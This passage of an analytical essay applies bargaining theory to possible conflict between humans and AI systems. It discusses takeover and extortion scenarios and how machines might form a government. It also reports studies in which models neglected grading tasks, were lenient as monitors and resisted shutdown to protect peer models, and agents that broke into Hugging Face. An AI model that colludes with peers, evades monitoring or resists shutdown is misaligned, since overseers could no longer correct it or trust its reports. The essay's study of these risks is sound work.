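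This is a good reason not to assume that every conflict ends in destruction, but jellyfish don't live on land that people want. Sheep farmers had a more direct conflict with wolves, which hunters eventually wiped out in Britain. The rivals we see coexisting today are also the ones that survived, so looking only at them makes such conflicts seem less destructive than they are.

Barnett argues that machines would have less reason to harm people as people became weaker. Hunter-gatherers rarely get in the way of what the rest of us want, because they control so little of the world. If they ran major governments, people who disagreed with them would have a reason to oppose them.

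Fearon's model supports this up to a point. Suppose the machines would win a war 99 percent of the time and the war would destroy 2 percent of all resources. If they fought, the machines could expect to end up with about 97 percent of the original resources. If humans held 10 percent, the machines would have only 90 percent in peacetime, so they would gain by attacking. If humans held 2 percent, the machines would already have 98 percent and would lose by attacking.

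People would therefore be safe from attack if they held no more than about 3 percent of resources. To live as well on that share as they did before AI, by Mohseni's measure of welfare, they would need resources to be about 34 times as productive in human hands as they were then. Hunter-gatherers have also lost a lot of land to farmers and miners who didn't see them as a threat.

Humans who held 10 percent could avoid the war by giving up about 7 of those 10 percentage points. The commenter called such a settlement extortion and warned that the machines could demand more as soon as people had complied. As the machines came to have less to lose from war, the terms would get worse, until they were offering people a painless death in return for not resisting. That would still count as a successful bargain in Fearon's model if the alternative was a painful death.

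Barnett replied that machines would create so much wealth that even people who faced extortion would probably be better off than if AI had never existed. That could happen, but bargaining doesn't guarantee it.

Barnett also gives reasons to expect machines to treat humans better than people treat wild animals. Humans can negotiate and make agreements, and they might enhance their own abilities to keep up with machines. Machines might protect weaker agents because they expect newer machines to overtake them one day, much as people protect the old partly because they expect to grow old. But as with property, machines could agree to protect only each other.

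Goldstein limits the model to machines of roughly human power. It doesn't apply when one side is far stronger, as people are compared with ants. As the gap in power grows, the stronger side comes to lose almost nothing by going to war, and the range of possible deals shrinks until the weaker side's share is close to zero. Salib and Goldstein accept this limit but think few machines would become that powerful. A machine would need weapons that were easy to build and left the world's resources intact. It would also have to win before people could wreck the power stations and chip factories it wanted to keep.

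## Who would take which side

The bargaining examples put all humans on one side and all machines on the other. Wars between peoples have rarely divided so neatly. When Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about a thousand Spaniards and many tens of thousands of local allies, mainly from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans won privileges by helping him, but they also became subjects of the Spanish king.

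Humans might likewise side with a machine against other humans, and machines might side with humans against other machines. Suppose three parties, people and two machines, are equally strong and have unrelated goals, and any two could defeat the third and divide resources worth 1. If the machines agree to take half each, people can offer one of them 0.6 to change sides, which leaves people with 0.4 instead of nothing. The abandoned machine can then offer people 0.5. A better offer can break any alliance, and the machines have no more reason in this example to ally with each other than with people. They would need a further reason to side with each other, such as a common goal or a shared danger that people will switch them off.

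### Machines together against humans

Goldstein considers the objection that machines couldn't fight a war because they have no government. He answers that they could develop one in steps. They might begin with small joint actions, such as strikes at companies that employ AI workers. They might then pool money for something that benefits them all, such as research into more capable AI, and adopt a voting rule for joint decisions. Later they could fund a police force to protect machines from attack, and eventually tax each other to support it. Machines could vote online, pool money in cryptocurrencies and use cyberattacks to punish rule-breakers. Very large AI corporations might also become powerful enough to rival a state.

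The early steps are harder than they look. A strike works only if the employer can't easily replace the strikers, and a company whose agents stopped work could often rent a competitor's model the same day. Pooling money is difficult too. Suppose 100 machines could each pay 10 units into a research fund, and every unit in the fund is worth 0.05 to each machine. If all pay, each gets 50. But a machine's own 10 units bring it only 0.5, so each does better by letting the others pay. Taxes would solve this, but they come last in Goldstein's sequence.

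Copies of one model might cooperate more easily, depending on their goal. If every copy's goal is to have digits of pi calculated, no matter by which machine, one copy's progress helps them all, and paying into the fund makes sense. If each copy's goal is to keep its own town's water running, the copies could compete for pumps and power just as unrelated models would.

Machines could also fight without a state. Goldstein points out that most wars today are civil wars, and he imagines people and machines as two ethnic groups in one country. Poorly coordinated machines might still wage a guerrilla campaign, especially where political institutions are weak. He thinks denying machines any rights would give them a strong incentive to rebel, and that a successful rebellion could create an AI state.

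Simon (2019) argues in *Will computers revolt?* that thinking machines are more likely to compete with each other than with us, because they will want energy and factories rather than our food or mates. He acknowledges that people need energy too. But two machines with insatiable goals would have little reason to stay allies once they had defeated everyone else.

### Models that protect other models

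The main experimental evidence that machines might take each other's side is *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper that researchers at two Californian universities presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They gave a model a routine job, such as grading another model's work, and let it learn about their past interactions. If it did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Nobody told it to protect the other model, but all eight models tested did so at least some of the time, at rates of up to 99 percent.

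The rates depended heavily on the model and its relationship with the peer. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash protected a peer with which it had a good history in 99.7 percent of trials in one scenario. Gemini 3 Pro reached 97 percent in another. Both figures are among the highest. The models protected uncooperative peers too, but less often. Most also protected themselves more when they knew a peer existed. Gemini 3 Pro resisted its own shutdown in 31 percent of trials with a peer present and 1 percent without one.

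The coffee robot's reasoning can't explain this, because these models had to neglect their task to save the peer. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts also didn't stress reaching a goal.

The models may simply have imitated people. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai says in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) that he would expect this behavior from models trained on human data, because "humans are protective by default". Other critics in the article suspect that the models recognized that the test was artificial, or object that the study treats the models too much like people. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and implies no motive.

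Training models to avoid causing harm could also have affected their behavior in cases the designers never intended. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior fits this explanation well. It often refused the job openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeal.

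A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested whether the models were loyal to machines in particular. In some trials it replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose her job if the model gave her a low score. The four models tested showed no significant difference between protecting her and protecting an AI, which suggests general leniency more than loyalty to machines. With about 50 trials per condition, the test could have missed a modest preference for machines but should have detected a strong one.

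The replication confirmed that models favor peers they have worked well with, though its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results when it ran that model again. The behavior did not consistently increase with ability. Smaller models in one Alibaba family generally protected peers more than larger ones did. Extra reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective and GPT-5.2 less so.

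Agents can also help each other outside an experiment. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had set up a message board and taken unauthorized actions to help their peers. That is a form of collective action, but agents can cooperate on a task without siding against people.

### Loyal machines against rogue ones

LeCun's hope that defender machines will police dangerous ones depends on the defenders reporting what they find. Song warned on social media, as Axios reports, that if a monitor protects its peer, "the entire oversight architecture breaks". A monitor could cause this just by being lenient with its peer, even if it doesn't hate people.

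In Mohseni's model of selection, leniency makes it easier for misaligned machines to spread. In the earlier example where machines monitored each other, misaligned ones died out if they made up less than 50 percent of the population. If aligned monitors let off a quarter of the offenders they find, that threshold falls to 33 percent. If they let off more than half, misaligned machines can spread even when they start out very rare.

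An offender would also have a reason to help its monitor, because models protect cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones. People could make such favoritism harder by hiding past dealings from the monitor, as universities hide students' names from examiners. They could also plant known offenders and check whether the monitor reports them. If the monitor fails to report one offender in ten and can't tell which cases are planted, there is a 96 percent chance that it will miss at least one of 30 planted offenders and be exposed.

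Simon thinks machines would police each other out of self-interest, because a rogue machine would endanger the others too. They would track it down and destroy its backups. He also thinks they would see a machine that wantonly harmed humans as we see a person who tortures animals, and would wonder what it might do to them.

This gives people some protection against a machine that attacks indiscriminately. It gives them much less against one that takes their farmland for solar panels, since other machines might want the panels. Similarly, people prosecute a man for torturing a dog but rarely prosecute a farmer for draining a marsh full of frogs. Simon himself says machines might not care about famine or disease among humans.

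If self-interest isn't enough, the defenders have to care about people's actual welfare rather than a measure of it. Mohseni calculates how a poor measure weakens this care. Suppose defenders give a weight α of 0.9 to a safety score, but only half of that score tracks human welfare and the other half never changes. They would bargain as if they gave human welfare a weight of 0.82. In one of the earlier examples people needed a weight of 0.84, so these defenders would fall short.

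Winning wouldn't end the problem, because the defenders would then be the strongest machines left. In AD 193, the Praetorian Guard, which protected Rome's emperors, murdered one and auctioned the throne. LeCun's defenders would have authority only over other machines, but such a limit restrains the strongest party only if it wants to obey or someone else can replace it. Defenders could reduce the number of systems that people must align very well, but those systems would have to be the most powerful ones.

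### One group of people and its machines

Some people could do well from machines while most did badly. Mohseni shows that a group has little leverage if the machines can get what they need from someone else. Suppose the machines need technicians for their power stations, and either of two identical towns could supply them. Each town had a welfare of 0.63 before AI and will fall to 0.32 if it gets no deal. If one town asks for a welfare of 0.6, the other can ask for 0.55 and win the contract, and they will keep undercutting each other until they are asking for only 0.32. This happens even if the machines would stop completely without technicians, because the machines don't need them from any particular town.

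The towns could avoid this by bargaining together, since the machines would then have nowhere else to go. But each town would be tempted to sign its own deal. A single owner of a scarce input doesn't have this problem. The Dutch company ASML, for example, has long been the only seller of the equipment that prints the most advanced chips.

Mohseni also computed an example in which 5 percent of the population controls what the machines depend on. These people stay better off than before AI, even if the machines don't care about them at all, until the machines can produce more than 92 percent of their maximum output alone. Everyone else needs much more from the machines:

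| Machines' independence (θ) | Weight α the 5 percent need | Weight α everyone else needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.96 |

When θ is 0.5, a weight of 0.73 is enough to keep the population's average welfare above its level before AI. Machines with a weight of 0.75 would therefore raise average welfare but leave 95 percent of people worse off, and a government that tracked only the average would miss those losses.

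But the example assumes that most people have less bargaining power than the small group and would lose more in a conflict. When Mohseni gives most people the same bargaining power and losses as the small group, they need no alignment when θ is 0.5. The undercutting between the two towns is one reason to expect most people to have less bargaining power, but how much less is an open question.

If the machines obey the small group, α measures how much that group cares about everyone else. Mohseni calls this "the alignment question, asked of people". The same question arises if people try to keep AI safe by controlling the supply of chips, because only whoever controls the chips would have the leverage.

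Simon also worries about owners who use machines to sway opinion or manipulate markets. He expects the danger to be brief, because more advanced machines will consider the long-term common good and refuse destructive orders. But an owner who wants power has good reason to buy a machine that doesn't refuse. A machine that could refuse him might also refuse a legitimate government, so this protection against bad owners somewhat reduces people's control over machines.

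People who attacked the machines would face the people who profit from them. Simon compares the attackers to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed the machines that threatened their trade. Soldiers killed some of the Luddites in 1812, and courts later had others hanged. He argues that destroying computers would achieve even less, because owners could reload the software from backups. His argument holds for software but is weaker for chip factories, which take years to build. He thinks a general uprising is unlikely as long as people are comfortable.

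Machines could favor their users without anyone planning it. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) asked language models to choose between items, such as products and research papers, using descriptions written by humans or by AI. The models usually preferred the AI's descriptions, and did so more often than human judges, which suggests that better writing wasn't the only reason. The descriptions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models may behave differently. If the bias persists, a shopkeeper could get around it by having an AI write her advertisements. People who couldn't afford an AI or didn't want one would lose out, and at least some of the gains would go to people who used one.

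### Humans divided over rights and succession

People may also take the machines' side on principle. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis forecast in his 2005 book *The Artilect War* that this would lead to the worst war in history, which could kill billions of people. He expected humanity to split over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than people. "Cosmists" would see building them as humanity's highest purpose, and "Terrans" would see it as an intolerable risk. The Terrans would have to strike before the artilects existed.

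His forecast fits the pattern of a commitment problem, because the Cosmists couldn't make promises for machines they hadn't yet built. It also assumes that people will divide firmly enough into two camps to fight. Many would fall between them, such as an engineer who fears AI but needs her salary. Opponents of data centers in Ohio have used ballots, and they were concerned more about water and electricity than humanity's purpose.

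Some prominent scientists do hold something close to the Cosmist view. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), said in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to think it inevitable:

1. No single body speaks for humanity or decides what it will do.
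2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first reason is a good answer to anyone who expects humanity to act as one side. The last is the least convincing, since intelligence and leadership are only weakly linked among people. Sutton could reply that the gap in intelligence between humans and machines will be far larger than the gap between any two people. But even if succession will happen, it may not be good. Sutton thinks people could be proud of such successors, as parents are of their children, but parents don't usually expect their children to take food the parents need.

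More people may defend machines out of affection than for philosophical reasons. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. The company restored the old model for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over protests, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. A small group had helped delay the shutdown by about six months, although the model had done nothing to resist. If users defend most strongly the models that please them most, companies will find it hard to retire a model that flatters its users, even if it is bad for them.

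Other people want to settle the question of rights before the idea of AI rights gains much support. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Utah's law also denies it to lakes, plants and animals. These laws conflict with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property and make contracts.

Goldstein suggests that giving machines citizenship, or a democratic state of their own, could help keep the peace. But unlike any human minority, machines with citizenship could copy themselves to gain votes. In a town with 10,000 voters, a machine that made 10,001 copies of itself would win every election if each copy had a vote. Allowing one vote per model would prevent this, but someone would then have to decide when a modified copy counted as a new model.

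Denying machines personhood doesn't stop them from controlling property, either. A company can own land and sign contracts in all three states, and its human directors could follow a machine's advice on every decision. The machine would own nothing, but some people would have a financial interest in defending what it controlled.
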